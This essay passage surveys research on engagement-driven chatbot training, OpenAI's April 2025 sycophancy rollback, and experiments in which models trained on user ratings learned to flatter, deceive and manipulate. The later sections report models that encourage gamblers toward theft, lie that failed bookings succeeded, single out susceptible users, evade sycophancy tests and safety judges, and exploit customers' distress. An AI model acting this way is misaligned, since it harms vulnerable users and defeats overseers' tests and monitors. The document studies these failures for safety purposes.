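Meta changed the chatbot's weights, which Chai had not done in 2023. In week-long tests, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised engagement. The largest increases were 8.8 percent in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4 percent in how much active users did with them.

The exception was version 12, which the reward model scored higher than its predecessor in about 71 percent of comparisons on users' conversations, well above the usual 50 to 65 percent. But active users' engagement fell by 2.9 percent, and the characters had started using far too many emojis. The training had produced replies that scored well with the reward model but that people didn't like. Meta noticed because engagement fell, and it has since treated a rate above 65 percent as a warning. It would have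 no such warning if engagement rose while users became worse off. Nie and colleagues judge their models by engagement, safety and how well the characters stay in character, and don't ask users later whether they were glad of the time they spent.

Even explicit feedback can end up serving engagement. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) compared possible training signals for Meta's general assistant, Meta AI, by how well they predicted that a new user would still be active in the second week. "Love" reactions predicted this better than thumbs-up ratings did. OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings to train an April 2025 update to ChatGPT.

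Other companion companies disclose little about their training, and Nie and colleagues call the field largely opaque. Their finances are also becoming harder to follow. MiniMax, a Chinese company, earned more than 60 percent of its 2024 income from the companion app Talkie and its Chinese version. *Apple removes Chinese AI chatbot from App Store over child safety concerns* (Singh, 2026) reports that the company stopped publishing that share separately this year.

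### What engagement leaves out

Irvine and colleagues assume that people keep talking to a chatbot because they enjoy it. That is often true of people who open an entertainment app to be entertained. Researchers can test such an assumption by asking people what they wanted and comparing their answers with what an engagement-driven system gave them. Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan, who had earlier studied assistance games, did this for Twitter with four colleagues in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025).

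Unlike Chai's reward model, Twitter's ranking was personalised. It predicted whether each user would take any of ten actions on a tweet, such as replying to it or lingering on it for two minutes. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed together and said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

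The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the most recent ones, in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Participants' judgement | Ranked tweets compared with recent ones |
|---|---|
| The author is angry | +0.47 |
| The author is hostile to the other political side | +0.24 |
| I want to see tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| I want to see tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |

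Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. Yet they only slightly preferred its tweets to a simple list of recent ones, and they liked its political tweets less. The slight overall preference is evidence against the idea that engagement ranking mostly shows people things they don't want. The mismatch between time spent and preference was concentrated in politics, where anger may hold people's attention without pleasing them.

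Milli and colleagues also built an alternative feed for each person from the ten tweets that person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Tweets attacking the other side were about as common as before. Giving people what they say they want can therefore have its own drawbacks, although the ten tweets came from a pool of only about 20, half of them selected by engagement. In a further test, breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side.

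The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The audit also captured a single moment, so it can't show lasting effects. Other experiments on Facebook and Instagram lasting up to three months found no significant change in how users felt about the opposing party. The ranking has changed since 2023, but 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports new research showing that the site, now called X, still puts engagement first.

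The gap between what keeps people engaged and what they want could be larger for a companion chatbot than for a feed, because the chatbot writes its replies for one reader, while a feed can only choose among existing posts. Nobody has yet established how much harm this gap does. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) found growing evidence that chatbot use is associated with emotional and relational harms, but little evidence that particular design features cause them across the population.

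### Building recommenders around what people endorse later

Some people concerned with AI safety see hope in the same gap, because a system that can learn what makes people click might also learn what they are glad to have seen. *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (Vendrov and Nixon, 2019) argues that recommender systems should aim for what users would want on reflection. In its imagined example, a user tells the system that she wants to get fit or see more of her friends, and the system adjusts its suggestions. Once a month it might show her how she has divided her time between, say, politics and entertainment, and ask how she would like to divide it.

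They thought this work would also help with more powerful AI. Recommender systems have billions of users and face constant attempts at manipulation, so researchers could quickly find out which ways of learning human values hold up. This argument resembles the commenter's reply to Critch about preferences on reflection, and it suggests that preference learning is more useful than Critch's score of 1 out of 10 implies.

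The essay originally blamed recommenders for damaged relationships, reduced mental capacity and political radicalisation. After a commenter challenged the sources, Vendrov and Nixon added a correction in October 2021 calling the evidence for these harms "quite weak and speculative". They said their main argument didn't depend on that evidence. The commenter thought the evidence mattered more than that, because changing a system without knowing what is wrong with it could easily make it worse. If people are asked for their considered judgement, they might remove all the "unvirtuous fun" from their feeds, get bored and leave. A reward model trained on too few such judgements might also give high scores to harmful posts unlike any in its training data.

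Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes a more modest change that seems to have worked without any attempt to learn each person's considered wishes. Over two months, researchers compared an engagement-ranked feed and a chronological one with a third that made extremely active users and toxic posts less prominent. The third feed cut people's exposure to toxic content, and they still enjoyed the platform.

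Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) outlines a system that would attempt this. It would ask users to rate some posts a few days after they saw them, and combine those ratings with the users' natural interests, occasional interviews and requests such as "I need something light but not mindless". The same approach could work for a companion app. If Chai had asked the woman the next morning which reply she would have preferred, she might have chosen "Sleep well".

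But she would have to answer the question, and most people don't. An engineer who works on Netflix's recommendations replied to Vendrov and Nixon that only a small fraction of customers rate anything, and that few use the controls they already have. On Chai's curve, a reward model trained on one hundredth of the examples loses about 23 percentage points of the gain in conversation length, and next-day ratings could easily be scarcer than that. Forethought suggests using a small number of careful ratings to find everyday signals that predict them. This would reduce the problem if such signals exist.

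A system that learned people's considered wishes could also be used against them. Vendrov and Nixon wrote that a control for turning anger down can also turn it up, and that a system able to serve someone's long-term goals can become deeply embedded in that person's life. Forethought calls the versions that manipulate people "fallen angels". A companion that knew the woman wanted to be asleep by eleven could say goodnight at half past ten to help her, or start a good story then to keep her up.

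The largest obstacle is money, because advertising rewards platforms for the time people spend on them. Forethought expects platforms to resist add-ons that filter their feeds, but hopes that people will pay for something they prefer on reflection. The Netflix engineer similarly argued that a company funded by subscriptions should want satisfied customers more than long viewing hours. But subscriptions can also reward long conversations. Companion apps such as Chai earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, as *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) notes, and their revenue depends directly on engagement. In 2022, Chai limited people who didn't pay to 70 messages a day, so the longer a chatbot kept someone talking, the more likely they were to reach the limit and have a reason to subscribe.

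## The April 2025 ChatGPT update trained on users' thumbs-up ratings

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, says the update was meant to make the default personality feel more intuitive and effective, whereas Chai had set out to keep users talking. But one of the changes was a new training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI pooled this feedback across users, and ChatGPT then had 500 million of them each week.

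### From release to rollback

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored usage and user reports over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something had gone wrong. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

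The update caused worse problems than compliments. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a longer account published on 2 May, OpenAI admitted that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations to celebrate feeling hungry and dizzy. ChatGPT replied with lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew". *The User Is Always… a Genius!* credits the exchange to Bloomberg.

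OpenAI at first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. By 2 May it was blaming a combination of several changes in the update, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone, but together they seemed to have weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no figures that would let anyone check it.

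It is also unclear how new the use of thumbs ratings was. OpenAI's first account described them as a normal part of how it shapes its models, while its second said this update had introduced a reward based on them. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings differently, for instance to choose training examples. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a general effect, and the experiments with memory profiles came later.

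### How a second reward can change which answer wins

OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several reward signals at once, covering things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. A simple way to combine two of them is a weighted average:

total reward = (1 − w) × primary reward + w × thumbs reward

Suppose the user with money worries says she will resign tomorrow without another job, and asks whether this is a good plan. The model writes two answers. The scores here are invented.

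| Answer | Primary reward | Thumbs reward | Total if w = 0.2 | Total if w = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'd wait for another offer, since your rent has just gone up." | 0.8 | 0.4 | **0.72** | 0.64 |
| "Trust your instincts. You deserve better than that place." | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | **0.66** |

The primary reward scores the cautious answer 0.3 higher than the flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 0.5 higher. If the thumbs reward has weight w and the primary reward has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer has the higher combined reward when 0.5w > 0.3(1 − w), or w > 0.375. Raising w past that point makes the flattering answer score higher even if the primary reward stays the same and nobody decides that flattery is good.

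The same arithmetic shows how changes that look fine separately can fail together. If OpenAI had added two signals, each with a weight of 0.2, that scored the answers as the thumbs reward does, either one alone would have left the cautious answer well ahead, but their combined weight of 0.4 would have made the flattering answer win. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether the memory and data changes acted through rewards in this way, or what its primary signal consists of.

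Thumbs ratings contain useful information because, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But ChatGPT users normally rate the only answer they got, whereas contractors who compare two answers can see an alternative. Users also tend to rate an answer straight away, before they have acted on the advice and found out whether it was any good.

### Why the tests didn't stop the release

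OpenAI's automated tests covered maths, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests mostly measured what a malicious user could do with the model, so they weren't much use for finding harm to a well-meaning user who wanted reassurance.

OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product on different groups of people. The users seemed to like it, but OpenAI judged the update partly by thumbs ratings, which it had also used in training. A model that had learned to earn more thumbs-ups would do well whether it had become more helpful or more flattering. Meta caught its emoji-filled version 12 because people used it less, but OpenAI saw no such drop in use.

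The best evidence of a problem came from staff who chatted with the model before launch. Some thought it felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and didn't name sycophancy as the problem. No launch test measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and its researchers were already studying emotional reliance. OpenAI had to weigh a vague complaint from a few experts against favorable data from users. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

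A test for sycophancy isn't especially hard to design, but it needs questions where the pleasing answer differs from the right one, such as the Reddit quarrels that Jain and colleagues used. An A/B test on ordinary conversations mixes those questions with thousands of others where the right answer is also the pleasing one.

### People approve of advice that makes them less willing to apologise

The incident showed that users could like a sycophantic model on average, but it did not show how the model's advice affected them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured both in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

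They first tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. On 2,000 posts where readers of the same Reddit forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong, the models took the poster's side 51 percent of the time.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined being in one of four quarrels. In each, Reddit readers had blamed the person asking, while GPT-4o had sided with them. Participants read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third experiment, people spent eight turns chatting about a quarrel from their own lives with a model that the researchers had set up to be sycophantic or not. The table shows how much the sycophantic version changed people's answers on seven-point scales.

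| | Imagined quarrel, first experiment | Imagined quarrel, second experiment | Real quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of coming back for more | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own quarrels, but all four went in the same direction. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the quarrel. About 75 percent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received endorsement.

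People who rate such answers may not realise that they are rewarding flattery. Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair". In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some people that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but its flattery influenced them just as much. Making the tone friendlier or more mechanical also made no significant difference to how they judged the quarrel.

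The experiments had no neutral version, because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. The gap in ratings could therefore come as much from disliking criticism as from liking praise. This hardly matters for training, since the endorsing answer gets the higher reward either way. A more important limit is that the researchers measured intentions immediately after a single exchange, so nobody knows how many participants would have apologised a week later anyway.

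The results also suggest that a reward built from users' ratings would leave out other people affected by the assistant's answers, even if every user judged her own interests perfectly. When a user asks about a quarrel with her flatmate, for example, the flatmate can't rate the answer, though it may persuade the user not to apologize.

### Approval before and after people act

Anthropic has studied what people approve of in real conversations with Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment", meaning that a conversation leads someone to hold less accurate beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really theirs, or act against their values. Transcripts rarely show what a person did next, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for these outcomes. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each relevant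 conversation on a four-level scale from none to severe.

| What the conversation could distort | A typical severe case | Frequency of severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms that a user is the target of a surveillance plot | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | A user relies on Claude for moral verdicts about a partner | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | A user has Claude script message after message and sends them unchanged | 1 in 6,000 |

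Sharma and colleagues estimate that even at these low rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases of the first kind among them. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 percent of those about software. All these figures are rough. Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

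The researchers ran the same analysis on over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion got more thumbs-ups than average. Approval fell well below average when there were signs that someone had acted on Claude's words, for example by sending a message it had drafted. Some of these people wrote that they immediately regretted the message or that "it wasn't me". However, people who had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave more thumbs-ups than average.

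In April 2025, OpenAI proposed to fix this by giving much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Asking people a week later might reveal that they regret sending a message to an ex-partner. It wouldn't help someone who has become more convinced that her family is spying on her, because she would still be satisfied. For beliefs, a company needs some way to check whether the answer was true, which later ratings can't provide.

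The rated conversations are limited as evidence because few people press the buttons, and those who do may have had unusually good or bad experiences. We also can't tell how the same users would have rated a different answer. Cheng and colleagues' experiments provide better evidence on this point because the researchers assigned answers at random. They also found that people favoured the answer that was worse for their judgement, so the pattern in Claude's ratings probably isn't due only to who chose to give feedback.

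Finally, Sharma and colleagues tested whether a broader reward would correct for users' approval. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. For each prompt, they then picked the answer scored highest by a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. This did not change the share of disempowering answers much.

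That is better than a reward that favours them, but it offers little protection when rewards are combined. If the primary reward in the earlier calculation had scored both answers equally, any weight on thumbs ratings would have made the flattering one win. The prompts were artificial and the grading was noisy, and OpenAI says its own primary reward restrained sycophancy. Still, a developer can't assume that a generally sensible reward will counteract a bad one.

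### What the laboratories do now

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when user numbers look good, and to try some updates first on volunteers. It didn't promise to stop training on thumbs ratings. It also planned more personalisation, including a choice of personalities, because it said no single default can suit everyone. That choice would help users who want blunt criticism, but users who enjoy flattery could also choose a personality that flatters them.

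By 2026, OpenAI had gone from studying emotional reliance in research projects to including it in its published safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, lists it among six areas tested for users under 18. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor in all six. OpenAI built the tests from difficult cases, so the scores don't show how often the model fails in ordinary use. Emotional reliance also differs from sycophancy, since an assistant can flatter someone who has no attachment to it.

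Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured how often Claude was sycophantic when people asked what they should do in their own lives. Anthropic found about 38,000 such conversations in a sample of a million from March and April. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9 percent of them overall, 25 percent of those about relationships, and 38 percent of those about spirituality. The rate was 18 percent when the user argued with Claude's first answer and 9 percent when the user didn't, and users argued most often in conversations about relationships.

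Anthropic used these findings to train its next models. It identified ways people pushed back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or adding a lot of one-sided detail, and built artificial conversations around them. Claude wrote two responses to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles. The reward therefore didn't depend on whether a user was pleased. But the criteria that rewarded validating users' views showed that an AI judge can have blind spots too.

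Anthropic used user feedback at the testing stage. It took real conversations that people had shared through the thumbs buttons, where earlier models had been sycophantic, and gave the new model the first part of each. The earlier replies were presented as the new model's own, which makes it harder for the model to change course. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Claude Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other subjects.

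Anthropic cautions that it can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training, because many things change between models. The choice of conversations may also have contributed to the improvement. If some were conversations in which Opus 4.6 had already failed, the test would be harder on that model than on its successor. A fairer comparison would use conversations that neither model had seen and ask the people in them some weeks later what they had done with the advice.

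## A simulation in which models learned to manipulate susceptible users

Asking people weeks later about an assistant's advice is a good test only if the assistant hasn't changed how they judge it. A system rewarded for approval can raise its score by serving the user better or by changing what she approves of. Suppose an assistant talks for months with the user who has money worries. It could help her pay off her debts or convince her that debt is nothing to worry about, and she might approve just as strongly in either case.

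### Preferences that a system can change

Training methods usually treat a person's preferences as fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what can go wrong when preferences change. In the assistance games described earlier, θ stood for one person's preferences and stayed the same. In this paper, θ covers anything that affects how the person judges the system, including beliefs and moods, and it can change at every step, including as a result of the system's own actions.

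In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a recommender can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He dislikes the first one and scores it −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he scores each later one +100. The running total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. If the system plans at least three steps ahead and adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, its highest-scoring plan is to make him a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person can switch from one set of preferences to another but not back. If the person would be easier to please on average after the switch, a system that plans far enough ahead will do best by causing it.

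Making a recommender plan less far ahead removes this incentive but leaves others. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but reduces the user's trust later, so a recommender that plans only a short way ahead will show it, while one that plans further ahead may learn to avoid it.

A designer could also count the person's approval differently. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find a flaw in each:

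| What the system tries to satisfy | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Her preferences at each moment | It pays to change her early if she is easier to please later |
| Her preferences at the end | Her objections before the change count for nothing |
| Her preferences at the start | The system holds her to old views even if she has good reasons to change her mind |
| The preferences she would have developed without the system | It gives up on helping her improve on them, and can still influence her badly |
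| Her preferences at each moment, without altering how they develop | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| Her preferences at the next moment only | Quick tricks such as clickbait still pay |
| One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to decide which set that is |
| Every set of preferences she could come to have, none of which may rate the result worse than inaction | Inaction is often the only choice left |

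Ordinary RLHF comes close to satisfying the preferences a user has at the end of an interaction, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

The scores also don't distinguish good influence from bad. Bob's scores would be the same if the system had persuaded him to take up running, which he hated at first and later loved. Carroll and colleagues likewise note that a different story about the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. A rule strict enough to protect Bob from conspiracy theories could therefore also stop a tutor or therapist from doing their job.

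In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) object that following the most cautious of the eight rules would often mean doing nothing. They think AI systems will inevitably shape what people want, and they propose limits on how systems may do so. For example, a system shouldn't set someone's everyday wants against their deeper values, and the person should still endorse the result afterwards. But Bob would endorse his conversion once it had happened, so a person's later approval can't be the only safeguard.

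### Penalising shifts in preferences

Two years before the Bob example, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a more practical approach for recommender systems in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They suggested that before releasing a new recommender, a company should predict how it would change users. The company would train a model on records of what people had seen and chosen, then use it to simulate how their preferences would develop under the new system.

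To avoid having to define a bad change, they defined a few that seemed fairly safe and penalised departures from them. One was no change at all. The other was the change a person would undergo if the recommendations were random, as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. The training goal then adds up three values for each item a user picks:

goal = value to the user now + a × value under her starting preferences + b × value under the preferences she would have after random recommendations

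The weights a and b set how much the safer preferences count. In the experiment, all three terms counted equally. The table shows the average totals for simulated users.

| Recommender | Value to users now | Value under starting preferences | Value after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
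| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender without a penalty got the most engagement by shifting users towards tastes that made them more predictable. Judged by their original tastes, what these users ended up choosing had slightly negative value. The penalty largely prevented this, but it also reduced engagement, which the experiment equates with current value to users, by about 30 percent, a loss few companies would accept voluntarily.

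The penalised recommender was trained on all three values, so it predictably did well on the total. The researchers had also built the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded. Their more useful finding is that the predictions worked reasonably well even when the system had to learn from users' choices alone how preferences change. The penalty still prevented most of the shift when it used those learned predictions.

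Deciding which changes count as safe remains a weak point. Someone who discovers opera through a recommender has moved away from her starting tastes, and random recommendations might never have led her there. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes. They intended it to flag shifts for people to examine, which seems more realistic than using it to decide automatically which shifts to allow.

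### Training on simulated thumbs ratings

Carroll then worked with Marcus Williams and others to test whether a language model would learn to exploit its users' ratings in practice (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write roughly 128,000 opening situations for conversations. Another language model played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10.

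The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) then trained the model to write more replies like those in the first group and fewer like those in the second. Unlike DPO, KTO doesn't need two answers to the same prompt, so it suits the ratings that companies collect from ordinary users. The updated model held new conversations, received new ratings and trained again, until the ratings stopped rising.

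| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk: a user describes a temptation such as drinking, gambling or theft | Support for giving in | To encourage the user and leave out the consequences |
| Booking: a user wants a flight, hotel, table or ticket, but the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the failure | To claim that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
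| Advice: a user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A good first experience, if the user goes ahead | To play down the risks so that more users went ahead |
| Politics: a user asks a question that reveals an opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before this training, the model behaved well almost everywhere except in some of the advice conversations. Within a few rounds, it began to behave harmfully, and its behaviour became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling addiction wondered about selling medicine from her workplace to buy lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and told her how to keep anyone from noticing.

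The booking model's lies depended on the user not seeing the tool's error message. Its other, subtler tactic was to question the trip after a failed booking, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. The simulated error message included an instruction not to suggest booking again, which may have made this tactic easier for the model to find.

Williams and colleagues also asked a model trained on therapy talk to write out its reasoning before it answered. The model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes while openly planning to manipulate them. The training had not involved written reasoning, so the justifications somehow developed along with the behaviour. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but it could easily mislead a monitor that relied on it.

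### Singling out 2 percent of users

At first, every simulated user in the therapy setting rewarded encouragement. This was unrealistic, because many people who ask for help with an addiction want to hear the truth. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the users into a susceptible group, who rated encouragement highly, and a group who preferred sound advice. Each conversation began with a stored profile of the user, similar to an assistant's memory. The profile described susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

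Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them in harmful behaviour while giving the other 98 percent appropriate advice. Suppose, for illustration, that susceptible users rate encouragement 1.0 and caution 0.4, while everyone else rates encouragement 0.1 and caution 0.8. The model then earns the highest average rating by encouraging susceptible users and cautioning everyone else.

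| What the model does | Susceptible users (2 percent) | Other users (98 percent) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises caution to everyone | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.792 |
| Encourages everyone | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.118 |
| Encourages susceptible users only | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.804 |

Encouraging everyone would be disastrous for the model's ratings, but the model can treat susceptible users differently, so the majority's ratings don't protect them. When 2 percent of users are susceptible, targeting them raises each one's rating by 0.6 but the overall average by only 0.012, or about 1.5 percent, which hardly anyone watching overall satisfaction would notice. If p is the share of susceptible users, perfect targeting raises the average by 0.6p, which is positive however small p is. Making these users rarer gives the model fewer examples to learn from, but never makes caution earn higher ratings from them.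 In the experiment, the effect showed little sign of fading at 2 percent.

All users talked to the same model, which was trained on their pooled ratings. Separate weights for each user were unnecessary because the model could adapt its behavior to the profile in the prompt. Pooled feedback can therefore teach a model to treat individuals differently if it has information about who they are. Feedback from paid raters is safer in this respect because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general.

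### What happened when the researchers added safeguards

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety data into each round of training, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75 percent of the training data. This makes sense if the safety data contained few conversations like the ones being rewarded. A model can learn to refuse dangerous requests in general and still learn that a particular kind of user likes encouragement.

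The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried giving the judge a simple instruction, a set of written principles and a five-point harm scale. In another version, they used the rejected replies as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every case.

In the therapy and politics settings, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, with filtering, the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had worked but learned to steer users away from booking instead. Although the judge could see the error messages and had instructions to treat hiding them as deception, it let many of these conversations through, perhaps because a question about the weather looks harmless by itself.

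Standard tests didn't reveal the problem either. The researchers used two sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues' 2023 work and a test of toxic language. Training often left the scores unchanged, even for models trained entirely on susceptible users. The model trained with 2 percent susceptible users scored no differently from the original. Adding safety data improved models' test scores without making them much safer in therapy conversations, which could give a developer false confidence.

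The tests consisted of requests for things like quiz answers and feedback on poems. They didn't include a profile of someone who trusts the chatbot completely and wants permission to gamble, so nothing in them would prompt the behaviour the model had learned to use with such people. A better test would repeat the same request with different profiles and compare the answers. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting conversations like those used in training. A random sample of 100 from the 2 percent experiment would have an 87 percent chance of including at least one susceptible user. But only the developer normally has access to these conversations, and a judge model may miss the subtler cases.

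### Simulated users, a small model and planted cues

The most obvious objection is that no real people rated the answers. Simulated users can be poor substitutes, and in PRISM-X Kirk and colleagues found them much more sycophantic than real ones. Williams and colleagues admit that parts of their settings are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails and harmful choices that reliably turn out well at first, but say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge, not measure how often it would. The 2 percent result also means that only a small minority of real users would have to rate answers the way the simulated users did. That seems plausible, since some people seek approval for things they know are bad for them.

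The researchers had good reason not to test this on real people, since that would mean giving harmful advice to vulnerable users. They point to Wen and colleagues, who found in 2024 that RLHF could make models better at convincing human evaluators that wrong answers were right. This supports the idea that training can teach models to mislead real raters, but the study used factual and coding questions and didn't involve targeting particular people. The April 2025 ChatGPT update later showed that a model trained partly on real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could become more flattering, but there was no evidence that it singled out particular users.

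Williams and colleagues repeated the training on Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Harmful behaviour rose significantly in all of them, which suggests that the original result wasn't just due to a small model being unusually easy to corrupt. They expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective. This is a reasonable guess, but their own attempts to train over conversations of up to ten turns were too unstable to increase it.

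The objection about planted cues is harder to answer. The profiles almost told the model whom to target. Williams and colleagues responded with four variations, in which half the users were susceptible:

- **Obvious messages, no profile.** The model learned to target susceptible users even faster than before.
- **Ambiguous messages, no profile.** It struggled to tell users apart from one message but managed easily with two turns of conversation.
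- **Identical opening messages.** It had to identify users as they talked. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 percent of conversations with the others.
- **Favourite colour.** The profiles differed only in whether the user liked red or blue. The model learned that users who liked red were susceptible, again faster than in the original version.

The colour experiment shows that a model can exploit vulnerability without understanding it, using any detail that correlates with generous ratings. It also suggests that removing obviously sensitive facts from a profile won't necessarily prevent targeting. In the original experiment, the word "gullible" may have slowed the model down by making it more careful.

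But these variations don't show that weak cues would work when susceptible users are rare. With the invented scores above, encouraging a susceptible user gains 0.6 and encouraging anyone else loses 0.7, so encouragement raises the expected score only if the model is more than about 54 percent sure that the user is susceptible. If half of all users are susceptible, a cue needs to be only slightly more common among them than among the others. If 2 percent are susceptible, it has to be about 57 times as common. Describing someone as gullible can be that informative in a simulation that describes only susceptible users that way, but a worried tone or a late-night message probably isn't. Months of stored conversations might provide enough weak cues to add up to a strong one, which would make memory more dangerous in a system trained this way.

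### Later experiments and newer models

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the therapy, advice and politics settings. It concludes that safety training can increase or reduce the harmful behaviour a model learns, depending on how the environment is designed. This fits the mixed results of the original safeguards.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) found a milder effect in a simulation with different tasks. They trained two newer small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people, and the models learned from whichever message the majority preferred. Misleading or otherwise harmful content rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, for example, rose from 1.7 to as much as 4.8 percent.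 The exception was disinformation in Llama's posts, which fell from 7.8 to as little as 5.5 percent.

El and Zou also showed real people pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one after. People preferred the trained model's description in 56 percent of 925 comparisons, so what it had learned from a simulated audience carried over to real people to some extent. However, the audience was pooled, and the models had no information about individuals to target them with.

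Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested whether much newer models would exploit individuals when told to sell something. They first asked each of 15 models to choose between two options, such as a $420 refund and a $150 travel voucher. They then gave the model a hidden instruction to promote the option it had rejected, and had customers say either that money was extremely tight or that it wasn't an issue. Twelve models used distress or money worries that customers had disclosed to push the worse option. One told a customer to take the voucher because money was so tight.

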